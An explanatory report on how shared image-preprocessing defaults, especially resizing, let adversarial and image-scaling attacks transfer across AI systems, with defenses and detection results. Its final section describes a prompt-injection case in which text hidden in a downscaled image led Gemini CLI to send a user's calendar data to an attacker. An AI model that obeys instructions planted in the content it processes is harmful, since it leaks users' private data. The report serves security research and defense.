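# Shared preprocessing defaults as a source of transferable attacks across AI systems

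## How AI systems prepare their inputs, and why an attack can work on many of them

Before an AI system recognizes objects in a photograph, other software converts the uploaded file into a small grid of numbers, and only that grid reaches the model. Preprocessing is everything done to an input before it reaches the model: decoding, resizing, cropping and rescaling for an image, and comparable steps for speech or text. Developers commonly use a few public libraries for these steps and keep the default settings. Many also build on the same public models. An attacker who finds an input that exploits one of these shared components may therefore mislead every system that uses it, including products the attacker has never examined.

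### From a file to a prediction

For example, a user might send a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel JPEG photograph to a service built on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2015.

The first stage is decoding. A JPEG file stores a compressed description of the picture as a sum of wave patterns, and a decoder rebuilds the pixels using the inverse discrete cosine transform. *SysNoise* (2023) compared several libraries, including Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg, and found that they produced different pixel values from the same file. This is partly because libraries implement the same transform differently, and some use a faster version that may reduce image quality. Application developers rarely weigh this choice because the library comes with a decoder whose details are already set.

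The next step is resizing, because networks of this kind usually train on images of one fixed size. For the original ResNet-50 weights in TorchVision, PyTorch's image library, the documented preprocessing is to resize the shorter side to 256 pixels and then crop the central 224 by 224. These settings reduce the example photograph to 341 by 256 pixels and then to a square of 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent of the 12 million in the file. The resize uses bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of neighboring old ones. Nearest-neighbor interpolation instead copies a single old pixel.

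The software then normalizes each color value by dividing it by 255, subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. For red, the mean is 0.485 and the standard deviation is 0.229, so a value of 128 becomes 0.07 and the maximum of 255 becomes 2.25. Both constants come from ImageNet, the collection of labeled photographs on which the network trained, and they stay the same whatever pictures the service's customers send.

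The people who trained the network chose the input size, interpolation method and normalization constants, and anyone who downloads the network has a good reason to keep them. According to PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, there is no standard preprocessing, because it depends on how each model was trained, and a mismatch "may lead to decreased accuracy or incorrect outputs". TorchVision therefore bundles the matching steps with each set of weights. *SysNoise* measured the effect of a mismatch. A ResNet-50 that classified 76.39% of ImageNet test images correctly lost 0.98 percentage points on average when the image decoder was switched, and 0.75 when the resizing method was switched. A very small network for microcontrollers lost up to 9.31 points from resizing alone. Accuracy tests will show the loss from changing a default, but not any gain in security.

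Developers also copy settings from one another. In *How to preprocess input for pre trained networks?*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user asks where to find the constants for three networks. The reply is that all of TorchVision's pretrained models use the same ones, with a link to two lines of an example script. A configuration file on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, has the same six constants and size of 224, but uses bicubic interpolation instead of bilinear.

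Models with the same network design can use different preprocessing. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k* describes another version of ResNet-50, trained at 224 by 224 pixels and tested at 288 by 288, with sample code that loads the settings for that model. An attacker who needs to match the preprocessing exactly therefore has to find out which version a target runs.

The 150,528 normalized numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colors) then enter the encoder, a network that turns them into a shorter list of numbers describing the image's content (2,048 in ResNet-50). A final, task-specific model uses this list to produce the answer, such as a product category or a decision to block an upload. Training an encoder takes far more data and computing than training this final model, so developers often download a trained encoder and either use it unchanged or fine-tune it (train it further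 on their own task). PyTorch's developers did the same in TorchVision, whose models for detecting and outlining objects start from its classification networks.

### Adversarial examples, surrogates and transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they made barely visible changes to unrelated photographs and got a network to label every one an ostrich. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines it formally as an altered input x̃ that looks natural, is a very small distance ‖x − x̃‖ from a real input x, and gets a wrong output from the model.

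How an attacker finds such a change depends on what they know about the target. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) describes a white-box attacker as one who knows the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. This attacker can compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the model's error fastest, and change the pixels in that direction step by step.

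Other attackers can only query the target, sending inputs and reading the answers. They can use a surrogate model, which is a model that an attacker holds and uses in place of the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attack that trained a surrogate using only the target's output labels. Adversarial examples built on the surrogate were then sent to the target, a network hosted by the company MetaMind, which got 84.24% of them wrong. An attack transfers when it works on a system other than the one on which it was built. An attacker who cannot even send queries must rely entirely on transfer.

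Shared components blur this division between inspecting and querying. A company may keep its final model secret but still use a public resizing library and a public encoder, which anyone can download and study. An attacker then has white-box knowledge of those stages without ever querying the product.

### What a shared part guarantees

Write the whole system as f(x) = h(e(p(x))), where x is the file, p the preprocessing, e the encoder and h the final model. Suppose an attacker crafts an image A such that p(A) = T, where T is a grid of the attacker's choosing. Then

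f(A) = h(e(p(A))) = h(e(T)).

The right-hand side does not contain A, so the system behaves exactly as if T had gone straight into the encoder, and so does every other system with the same p, whatever its e and h. If T is the preprocessed form of an ordinary photograph B, so that T = p(B), then f(A) = f(B), and each of these systems treats A as though it were B. A can look quite unlike B to a person who opens the file at full size, because shrinking an image discards most of what the file contains. The attacker needs no gradient, no surrogate and no knowledge of the model. Better training does not help the defender, because the encoder and the final model receive a normal picture, different from the one the person saw, and may well classify it correctly.

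The argument also holds for systems that share only the early steps of p. Two files that become identical after resizing stay identical after every later step, so systems that decode and resize alike are equally exposed even if their normalization constants differ. The argument fails if the systems differ before or during resizing, or if the final model also receives information another way, such as through a second copy of the picture at full size. It also requires exact equality, so the guarantee no longer holds under a different decoder or interpolation method p′, where the grid p′(A) may be close to T or far from it.

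A shared encoder gives a weaker guarantee, because an attacker who adjusts pixels under a limit on visible change will usually get e(p(A)) and e(p(B)) close to each other but not equal. If they were equal, every h would again give the same answer for both. Nearby encodings usually produce the same answer, but in some products B may lie so near the boundary between two answers that the small remaining gap is enough to cross it. The final model h may also be unusually sensitive to the directions in which the encodings still differ, which the attacker cannot check without access to h.

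Fine-tuning weakens the guarantee further because it replaces e with a new encoder e′. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the new encodings of A and B is at most their old distance plus the two shifts that fine-tuning caused, one in each encoding. The attacker made only the old distance small. The shifts may be slight after light fine-tuning, in which case the attack probably survives, but after heavy fine-tuning they can be so large that the inequality no longer guarantees that the encodings are close.

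Even so, inherited weights give the attacker an advantage that equal performance alone does not. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider two networks that compute the same output for every input, although their internal encodings differ by a rotation. Any change to the input harms both equally. But if the rotation is random, a change designed for the first network's encoding and added to the second's is as likely to help the target as to hurt it. The average size of its effect is roughly √(2/πH) times the original, where H is the number of entries in the encoding. For ResNet-50, which has 2,048 entries, that is less than 2%.

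The theorem is an idealization, since a real attacker can change an encoding only by changing the input, but an experiment agreed with it. Gupta and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting point. Changes to the images transferred between the networks, but changes to the internal layers mostly did not, apart from occasional successes at the first layer, where the networks may have diverged least. Products that download the same encoder avoid this mismatch because their encodings use the same coordinates.

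### Transfer between models that share no part

When two systems share no code or weights, an attack on one can work on the other only because the models learned similar things. This transfer is not mathematically guaranteed, and the evidence for it consists of attack success rates.

Transfer rates varied widely from the beginning. Szegedy and colleagues trained six small models on handwritten digits and tested each on adversarial examples made for the others. The error reached 87.1% between two linear classifiers, but examples made for one of them fooled a network with two hidden layers only 2% of the time. Some examples also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data, which showed that they did not merely exploit accidents of one training run. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced the phenomenon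 to models' nearly linear response to small changes. The effects of thousands of tiny pixel changes then add up, and models trained for the same task tend to add them up in similar ways.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the tests to models of different kinds. Decision trees misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the transferred examples, and a neural network between 0.82% and 38.27%. A vote among five different kinds of model was still wrong on as many as 44.14%. By training a simple surrogate with 800 queries, they also made a classifier hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.19% of their inputs and one hosted by Google 88.94%. The comparison between kinds of model used small images of handwritten digits, an easier setting for an attacker than most current products.

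The clearest account of when such attacks transfer is a short derivation by Demontis and colleagues. Let g be the gradient of the target's error with respect to the input, and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's. An attacker who may change the input by a total length of ε, and who sees only the surrogate, does best to move along ĝ. For small changes the target's error then rises by about

ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ,

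where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would move along g itself and gain ε‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. Two unrelated directions among 150,528 pixel values would typically have a cosine of about 0.002, so substantial transfer between independent models means that training has pulled their gradients toward each other.

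In this account, transfer also depends on the size of the target's own gradient, which limits what any attacker can achieve, and on how much the surrogate's error surface changes when it trains on a fresh sample of data. An attack fitted to the quirks of one sample is less likely to work on another model. In experiments on handwritten digits and Android malware, attacks built on simpler and more strongly regularized surrogates usually transferred better. On the digits, this held even with a fifth of the surrogate training data and no queries to the target. The derivation assumes small changes to the input and the experiments used two-class problems, so the formula is better at explaining the pattern than at predicting how often attacks will succeed against a given product.

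Researchers now measure transfer mainly by the attack success rate, the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred methods and tests them under the same conditions. The tests used 1,000 images, allowed each color value to change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and mostly built the attacks on ResNet-50. The table gives some of the results for attacks that aim for any wrong answer. I-FGSM takes repeated small steps along the sign of the gradient, MI-FGSM adds momentum to those steps, and GRA is a later method in the same family. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like ResNet-50, while ViT and Swin are transformers.

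| Attack (success rate, %) | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 | 70.9 |

Near-certain success on the surrogate is a poor predictor of success on other models, and a better method can multiply the transfer rate. Attacks that aim for one particular wrong answer transfer less often. One such method in the review succeeded on every image against ResNet-50 but on only 0.9% against ViT, and the best of the methods designed specifically for such attacks reached 23.0% on ViT. By contrast, an attacker who controls the output of shared preprocessing can choose any substitute picture and get it into every system that runs the same code.

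The range is just as wide in other recent work. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) reports a transfer rate of 0.6% for one pair of models in a voting application. In experiments with 36 models, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that surrogates trained on adversarial examples, a standard way to make a model more robust, produced attacks that transferred significantly better than those from ordinary surrogates.

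Test conditions also affect these figures. Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial images in a normal format such as PNG or JPEG before testing, because several studies had used unrounded pixel values that such files cannot store. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* that many earlier tests had left out the target's own resizing and cropping. When they restored these steps, the targets' average accuracy under a basic attack rose from 86.16% to 87.79%. The attack was weak in either case, but the small difference suggests that ordinary preprocessing does little to stop attacks that depend on learned similarity. These attacks may remain almost as strong after a preprocessing change that would break an exact match p(A) = T.

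### Monoculture

A monoculture is a population of systems so alike that one flaw affects most of them. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can ruin a whole region's harvest if all the farmers plant the same variety.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that the most capable models are so expensive to train that only well-resourced developers can afford to build them, so many AI agents are likely to run on a few similar models and share their security flaws. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that this reliance creates single points of failure. When many applications use one model, "faults in that model can propagate across all applications that depend on it", and a single vulnerability can cause harm in several sectors at once. They add that models which appear independent may still share vulnerabilities, because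 separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. Replacing a flawed model is therefore a less certain fix than replacing a flawed resizing library, since the new model may have learned to process information in much the same way.

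## Images that change content when a standard library shrinks them

Attackers can achieve the match p(A) = T through ordinary image resizing. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) made a picture that shows a sheep at its full size of 672 by 224 pixels and a wolf after a standard library shrinks it to 224 by 224. A program built with Caffe, a deep-learning framework, labeled the shrunken picture a white wolf.

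The attack is useful wherever a person sees the large version of an image and a model sees the small one. A user could post a banned picture that looks harmless once an automatic filter resizes it. Someone could also add pictures to a public training set with labels that look correct to a human checker but don't match the resized pictures the model learns from, although Xiao and colleagues had no evidence that anyone had done so. The small version can also contain text, including hidden instructions to an AI assistant. If nobody looks at the large version, the attack is pointless because the attacker could submit the small image directly.

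### Finding the smallest change

Let S be the source image, which people should see, and T the smaller target image, which the model should receive. The attacker looks for a change Δ and submits A = S + Δ. When the attacker picks both S and T, the problem is

minimize ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε,

with every pixel of S + Δ between 0 and 255. The first expression adds up the squared changes to all the pixels, as a rough measure of how visible they are. The constraint says that no pixel of the shrunken image may differ from the target by more than ε. Xiao and colleagues set ε to 1% of the full range, or about 2.5 steps out of 255. This is slightly looser than an exact match, so an unusually sensitive model could still respond differently to A and to T.

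The problem is easy to solve because downscaling is linear. Common libraries resize an image in one direction and then in the other, and each new pixel is a weighted sum of old ones. The output D is therefore a product of matrices:

D = scale(S + Δ) = L(S + Δ)R.

If the source has m rows and n columns and the output has m′ rows and n′ columns, then L is an m′ by m matrix and R is an n by n′ matrix. Their entries depend on the algorithm and the two sizes, but not on the image. An attacker can work them out from a library's public code, or by resizing a test image and reading the entries from the result.

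The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, so this is a convex quadratic program, and standard solvers reliably find the best answer. A 672 by 672 image has more than 450,000 unknowns per color, so Xiao and colleagues solved the vertical step one column at a time and then the horizontal step one row at a time, losing a little precision.

### Why so few pixels matter

When a program shrinks a row of eight pixels to two with nearest-neighbor downscaling, it copies the first and fifth pixels and ignores the other six. If all eight start at 200 and an attacker changes the two copied pixels to 0 (black), both output pixels become 0. Averaging each group of four would instead give (0 + 200 + 200 + 200) / 4 = 150 for both output pixels, which is darker than 200 but far from black.

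The matrix R has one column of weights for each new pixel. The first column is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) for nearest neighbor and (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0, 0, 0, 0) for averaging. A source pixel with zero weight in every column can keep its original value, whatever the target is.

The effect is stronger in two dimensions. The scaling ratio β is the source length divided by the target length along one side, so here it is 4. Nearest-neighbor scaling of a square image at this ratio keeps one pixel from each 4 by 4 block, one sixteenth of the total, and these pixels alone determine the result.

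Quiring, Klein and colleagues, in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, turned this observation into a general bound. A downscaling algorithm places a small window, the kernel, at regularly spaced positions on the source and combines the pixels inside it. The kernel width σ is the number of source pixels that it reads along one side. The window moves by β pixels each time, so when β exceeds σ it jumps over some of them. If r is the share of source pixels that can affect the output, then

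r ≤ (σₕσᵥ) / (βₕβᵥ),

where the subscripts stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. With equal widths and ratios on both sides this is (σ/β)². The table gives the bound for three fixed kernels. The last column is the 4,000 by 3,000 photograph from the previous section, reduced to 341 by 256.

| Kernel | Width | Ratio 2 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 | Ratio 11.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 1 | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
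| Bilinear | 2 | 100% | 25% | 6.3% | 2.9% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 100% | 100% | 25% | 12% |

The attacker usually chooses the size of the uploaded image, which sets the downscaling ratio β. Suppose one output pixel has to change by c. Under nearest neighbor, the attacker changes one pixel in a β by β block by c, and the mean squared change over the block is c²/β². Under averaging, the smallest possible mean squared change is c², which comes from changing every pixel in the block by c. A larger source image therefore makes the attack fainter against nearest neighbor but not against averaging.

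Quiring and colleagues call the attack targeted aliasing. Aliasing occurs when a program samples a signal too sparsely to capture its fine detail. For example, a striped shirt in a shrunken photograph can show broad bands that are not in the cloth. Good resizing software smooths the image first to prevent this, which is called anti-aliasing. An attacker designs the fine detail so that sparse sampling turns it into the target picture.

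Some sizes make the attack easier than the table suggests. In OpenCV, the kernel for new pixel p is centered at (p + 0.5)β − 0.5 on the source. When the scaling ratio β is an odd whole number, this position falls exactly on a pixel, and the bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos kernels give zero weight to every neighboring pixel, so they behave like nearest neighbor. Quiring and colleagues found the same effect in TensorFlow 1.14 at every whole-number ratio.

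Eilg raised this worry on OpenCV's forum in *Image resizing* (2015), asking what happens when a 5 by 5 patch of blue pixels with one red pixel in the center is reduced to a single pixel. Eilg expected linear or cubic interpolation to return red, although the other 24 pixels were blue. That is correct by the formula above, since 5 is odd.

### Fixed and widening kernels

Popular libraries use the same names for their algorithms but implement them differently. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0, which PyTorch uses, and found these kernel widths:

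| Algorithm | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not offered | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

All of Pillow's resizing methods except nearest neighbor widen their kernel as the image shrinks, so they never skip a pixel. In the row of eight pixels, OpenCV's bilinear method computes the first new pixel from the second and third old ones, with a weight of ½ each. Pillow's bilinear method uses the first six old pixels, with weights of 5/28, 7/28, 7/28, 5/28, 3/28 and 1/28. If an attacker sets the second, third, sixth and seventh pixels to 0, OpenCV outputs 0 and Pillow outputs about 93.

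Quiring and colleagues attacked 600 ImageNet photographs, pairing each with a random target image of a different class. They used scaling ratios from 2 to 10 and VGG19, an image-recognition network that takes 224-by-224-pixel images. They counted an attack as successful against the model if VGG19's top five labels for the shrunken image and for the target overlapped. By this measure, the attack worked against nearest-neighbor, bilinear and bicubic resizing in all three libraries, with the lowest success rate, 87%, for Pillow's bilinear method.

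Whether people could see the attack depended on the library. The researchers showed attack images to 36 people and asked whether they could recognize the source's class, the target's class or an unrelated one. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most of the attack images went unnoticed at scaling ratios above 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, participants always spotted the target. An attacker could still force the desired output from Pillow, but only by visibly overwriting the source with the target. The participants knew they were looking for objects, so someone scrolling past a picture would probably notice less.

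The researchers then tried to hide the changes when attacking Pillow. At ratios between 4 and 5, they let the solver change two pixels freely in each window and the others by at most 10 steps. The success rate fell to 0% for bilinear scaling and 0.83% for bicubic.

### Fingerprinting four cloud services

To use this method on a commercial service, an attacker must know the service's input size and resizing algorithm. Fingerprinting, or working out such details from a system's responses, is easy here because developers choose from a short list of options. Xiao and colleagues noted that most popular image networks take a square input between 201 and 300 pixels wide, and that frameworks usually default to nearest-neighbor, bilinear or bicubic resizing.

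The search for a service's scaling settings covered 600 combinations of 100 sizes, two libraries (OpenCV and Pillow) and three algorithms. Each probe image contained four hidden pictures, of a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat. Each picture emerged under only one combination, so the animal that a service reported indicated its settings. Covering all 600 combinations required 150 probe images, and the search took a few minutes at most.

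They then collected 935 photographs in 17 categories, none of them sheep or similar animals, and cropped them to 800 by 600 pixels. From each they made an attack image with the same hidden target, a sheep.

| Service | Inferred input size | Inferred algorithm | Result on 935 attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 227 × 227 | OpenCV bilinear | More than 60% tagged "sheep" with confidence above 0.9 |
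| Baidu | 256 × 256 | OpenCV bicubic | All classified as sheep or goat |
| Aliyun | 224 × 224 | OpenCV bilinear | All classified as sheep or goat |
| Tencent | 224 × 224 | OpenCV bilinear | All classified as sheep or goat |

All four companies appeared to use the same library, and Aliyun and Tencent also appeared to use the same settings. If those two services also decode files the same way, an image made to shrink to a sheep on one will shrink to the same sheep on the other. To attack Azure or Baidu, the attacker has to recompute the image for a different size or algorithm, which takes computing time but no new technique.

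The experiment is better evidence that the attack can control the services than that people would miss it. Reducing 800 by 600 pixels to 224 by 224 gives ratios of about 3.6 and 2.7, at which a bilinear kernel can use up to 42% of the source pixels. The bicubic kernel inferred for Baidu would use all of them. Quiring's participants usually missed the target only at ratios above 5, so a careful viewer might well have noticed a sheep in many of these pictures. An attacker can avoid this by starting from larger photographs, if the service accepts them.

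Steps before the resize can also interfere with the attack. Cropping changes the scaling ratio and may remove pixels that the attacker relied on, while blurring mixes the altered pixels with their neighbors. Attackers can often compensate if they know exactly what the service does, but they have more to infer. Xiao and colleagues reported the weakness to the four companies before publishing. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and began working on a fix, and Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions.

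### Repairing the resize

A service could refuse any image that is not already the right size. This is impractical for most public websites, and even systems with their own cameras often need to resize images. For example, Nvidia's sample self-driving models took images of 200 by 66 pixels, but none of the cameras the company recommended produced that size.

The most direct repair is area scaling, which gives every pixel in a block equal weight. Quiring and colleagues tested it against adaptive attacks, which are designed around a known defense. One attack spread small changes over the whole block, and another changed a few pixels to black or white until the block had the right average. Both always produced the target class after resizing, but they also always ruined the source image. The researchers measured the damage with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a score in decibels that is higher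 when two images are more alike. They treated scores below 15 as a failed disguise and scores above 25 as a strong match. The two attacks averaged 8.6 and 6.7. Even when the attacker could pick the most suitable source for each target, the averages were only 16 and 12, and the target was still visible.

Area scaling does not completely remove the attack. In the row of eight pixels, it returned 150 instead of the 200 that the original picture would have given. These remnants no longer caused VGG19 to classify the image as the target, but they sometimes prevented it from recognizing the source.

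Quiring and colleagues designed a filter that runs before the resize, for cases where the right answer matters or where a developer has to keep a vulnerable algorithm. It finds the pixels that the algorithm will read and replaces each with the median of its neighbors, excluding any neighbors that the algorithm will also read. In the row of eight, the neighbors of both blackened pixels are all 200, so the filter restores them and the output is 200 again. The filter recovered the original prediction for at least 99.6% of attack images and hardly affected ordinary ones. To get a false value past the median, an attacker has to rewrite about half of the surrounding window, and participants noticed the change in the vast majority of cases. A faster version, which uses a random neighbor instead of the median, recovered between 88.1% and 97.7% of the predictions, depending on the library and algorithm.

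Both filters took far less time than running VGG19. But they neutralize an attack without revealing it, and a company may also want to know that someone is attacking it, or to check a collection of training images. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) compares ways to detect these attacks. The altered pixels form a regular grid, which produces peaks at predictable places when software breaks an image down into wave patterns. A detector that looked for these peaks classified every test image correctly when the attack had replaced the whole picture. Another, which applies the median filter and measures how much the image changes, was right 99.8% of the time. Comparing the image's brightness histogram before and after resizing, as Xiao and colleagues had proposed, was 98.9% accurate.

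Small changes are harder to detect. An attacker planting a backdoor, a secret pattern that later triggers a chosen answer, may need to alter only a corner of each training image. When the change was a black square of 225 pixels in the shrunken image, the best detection method was right 89.8% of the time, and most of the others did little better than guessing.

An adaptive attacker can also hide the peaks by adding false ones elsewhere. This cut the previously perfect detector's accuracy to 61.9%, while 99.3% of the attacks still worked. Detectors that compare pixels directly should hold up better, because enlarging a shrunken image cannot remove the hidden picture. For whole-picture attacks, this conclusion is based on the design of the enlarging algorithms and the earlier tests of the median filter, and was not tested against a new attack. The researchers recommend using both kinds of detector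 along with a safe resizing method.

### Attacking the resize and the model together

All these defenses assume that the attacker wants the shrunken image to show a completely different picture. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, instead made an ordinary adversarial example and used the resize to make its slight change even less visible in the large image.

Gao and colleagues assumed an attacker who can submit images and see only the resulting label. Existing attacks of this kind add random noise to an image, watch when the label flips, and estimate from this which direction leads most quickly to a wrong answer. On a large image, much of the noise is wasted on pixels that the resize discards. Gao and colleagues instead drew the noise at the model's own resolution and projected it back onto the large image, where it fell mainly on the pixels that the resize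 uses. Their images were 672 by 672 pixels and their ResNet-50 took 224 by 224. At this ratio of 3, OpenCV's bilinear method reads only one pixel in nine.

The table gives their success rates with an attack called HopSkipJump, under a fixed limit on the size of the change. They divided that size by the scaling ratio to make small and large images comparable.

| Target | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
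|---|---|---|
| Model alone, small images | 33.0% | 53.0% |
| Model with OpenCV resize, large images | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| The same with the median filter | 39.2% | 67.0% |

Even with the median filter in place, the combined attack succeeded more often than an attack on the model alone. The filter had seemed safe because replacing one picture with another, such as a cat with a dog, requires moving the median a long way. An adversarial example may need to move it by only a few steps, so the attacker can make small changes to some neighboring pixels without leaving a visible trace of another object.

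The attack also evaded three published detectors, two that compare the image with a processed copy and one that counts peaks. The change was too small for them to distinguish from normal variation. The stronger detectors of 2023 have not been tested against the combined attack, since Quiring, Müller and Rieck excluded it from their study, saying that it depends on the model.

Of the five defenses that Gao and colleagues tried, only the random filter withstood their attack. It worked mainly because on average it weights all the pixels in the window equally, as area scaling does, so no pixels have extra weight that an attacker could use to hide a change. Its unpredictability mattered less, because the attack targeted the filter's average behavior, which anyone can calculate. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers should use an algorithm that is robust by design rather than add filters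 to a weak one.

Gao and colleagues also tried the combined attack on Tencent's image service, using 100 photographs and up to 3,000 queries for each, at a cost of $1.18 per photograph. It succeeded on 51.7% of them, compared with 21.8% for the same method on small images. Tencent had told Xiao and colleagues that it was fixing its resizing method, but the much higher success rate on large images suggests that the service was still using a vulnerable one during this test.

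A combined attack lacks the guarantee that comes with p(A) = T, because the adversarial change is suited to a particular model and may not affect another model behind the same resize. The attacker's knowledge of which pixels affect the resized image does carry over, and it makes every model that uses those settings easier to attack. The same knowledge also helps when the attacker builds the example on a surrogate model. Gao and colleagues found that large images made this way fooled Tencent's service significantly more often than small ones, provided that the surrogate had been trained on adversarial examples. Those made on an ordinary surrogate did not transfer to the service at all.

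### Current defaults

A developer who calls a resize function without naming an algorithm gets the library's default, and some defaults have improved since the first of these attacks. The table lists the main defaults. A fixed-width kernel skips pixels when the image is shrunk by a factor greater than the kernel's width.

| Function | Default method | Kernel by default | Relevant changes |
|---|---|---|---|
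| OpenCV `resize` | Bilinear | Fixed | None; already linear in 2008 |
| TensorFlow `tf.image.resize` | Bilinear | Fixed | Wider kernel available as an option |
| Keras 3 image resize | Bilinear | Fixed | Wider kernel available as an option |
| Pillow `resize` | Bicubic | Widening | Widening since 2.7.0 (December 2014); nearest neighbor was the default until 7.0.0 (January 2020) |
| torchvision `Resize`, Pillow images | Bilinear | Widening | None for current Pillow versions |
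| torchvision `Resize`, tensors | Bilinear | Widening | Fixed by default until 0.17 (January 2024) |

OpenCV has changed least. *Learning OpenCV* (Bradski and Kaehler, 2008) already lists linear interpolation as the default. *Geometric Transformations of Images*, a tutorial for OpenCV 4.1.1, lists the same default but recommends area scaling for shrinking. Developers who leave out the interpolation argument therefore get a fixed-size kernel instead of the robust area method.

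Pillow made its important change to improve image quality, before anyone had published the attack. According to the release notes, *2.7.0 (2014-12-31)*, the bilinear and bicubic filters had until then computed each new pixel from a fixed block of source pixels, 2 by 2 for bilinear and 4 by 4 for bicubic, which Pillow's developers considered unsatisfactory for shrinking. The `resize` function still defaulted to nearest neighbor, the weakest choice. Pillow's *7.0.0 (2020-01-02)* announced a switch to bicubic, except for pure black-and-white images and images that store colors as numbers in a palette. Those still use nearest neighbor, so a program that resizes a palette image before converting it to full color remains exposed.

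TensorFlow 2's resize function has an `antialias` option that widens the kernel, but it is off by default. The R interface to Keras, which runs on top of TensorFlow and other frameworks, has the same setting (keras3, *Resize images to size using the specified interpolation method*).

Torchvision used to shrink the same picture differently depending on its format. It widened the kernel for a Pillow image, but by default it used a fixed kernel for a tensor, PyTorch's own array format. An attack could therefore work on one service and fail on another that ran the same version of torchvision with the same settings. Version 0.17 made anti-aliasing the default for both formats to make them consistent (PyTorch, *Resize*).

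A new default protects only developers who upgrade and have not chosen a resizing method themselves. *SysNoise* found that switching methods can reduce a trained model's accuracy, which gives developers a reason to keep the old default. Gao and colleagues warn that some systems may need retraining after a switch. Developers of new models can avoid this problem by choosing area scaling or a widening kernel before training.

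## Hidden instructions that appear when an AI assistant resizes an image

An attacker can use the same resizing trick to hide text. Many AI assistants now run on vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Such a model can read words that appear only in the shrunken image, and it may follow them as instructions. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model processes so that the model follows them.

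### A stolen calendar

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, released by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, demonstrates the attack on Gemini CLI, a program for using Google's Gemini models from a command line. The user had connected the program to Zapier, a service that links apps such as calendars and email, and then uploaded an image that looked harmless. The system shrank the image before it reached the model, and written instructions appeared in the smaller version, which the program did not show the user. The model followed these instructions and used Zapier to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address, without the program asking for approval.

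The researchers hid their text in the dark parts of a picture. One of their examples uses OpenCV's bicubic method, which calculates each new pixel from a weighted 4 by 4 block. At a scaling ratio of 4, the central four pixels have a weight of about 0.35 each, and the outer twelve have small weights that are mostly negative. Raising the red value of the central four by 50 therefore raises the new pixel's red value by about 70, although the block's average rises by only 12.5. The attacker repeats this across a dark area but leaves the letters dark, so they stand out against a red background in the shrunken image.

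Trail of Bits also got the attack to work on Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio (a Google site where developers try out models) and Genspark, an AI assistant from another company. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image, so even a user who checked the screen would not have seen the resized version that the model received.

Two defaults made the theft possible. The first, automatic downscaling, let the attacker hide the instructions. If the model had received the image at full size, the attacker would have had to leave the text visible or hide it another way. The second, automatic approval of tool calls, let the misled model leak data. Without it, the program would have asked the user to approve a calendar or email request during a task about a picture, and an attentive user would probably have refused.

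The second default came from the configuration for Zapier, not from Google. Gemini CLI has a `trust` setting that skips all confirmations for a connected tool server, and its documentation lists the default as false. The default Zapier configuration set it to true, so anyone who followed the standard setup turned off confirmations that Gemini CLI would otherwise have required.

Filtering the text that a model displays would not have stopped data from leaving this way. The security company Tenable, which found a different set of flaws in Gemini, explains that private data can leave inside a tool request, which bypasses many defenses in the user interface.

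### How far one image carries

Trail of Bits had to identify how each product resized images before attacking it. Nearest-neighbor, bilinear and bicubic scaling each require a different crafted image, and libraries also differ in how they smooth the picture and line up the old and new pixels. The researchers submitted test images with checkerboards, concentric circles, stripes and slanted edges. Blurring, false patterns and color errors in the results usually revealed which algorithm and library the product used.

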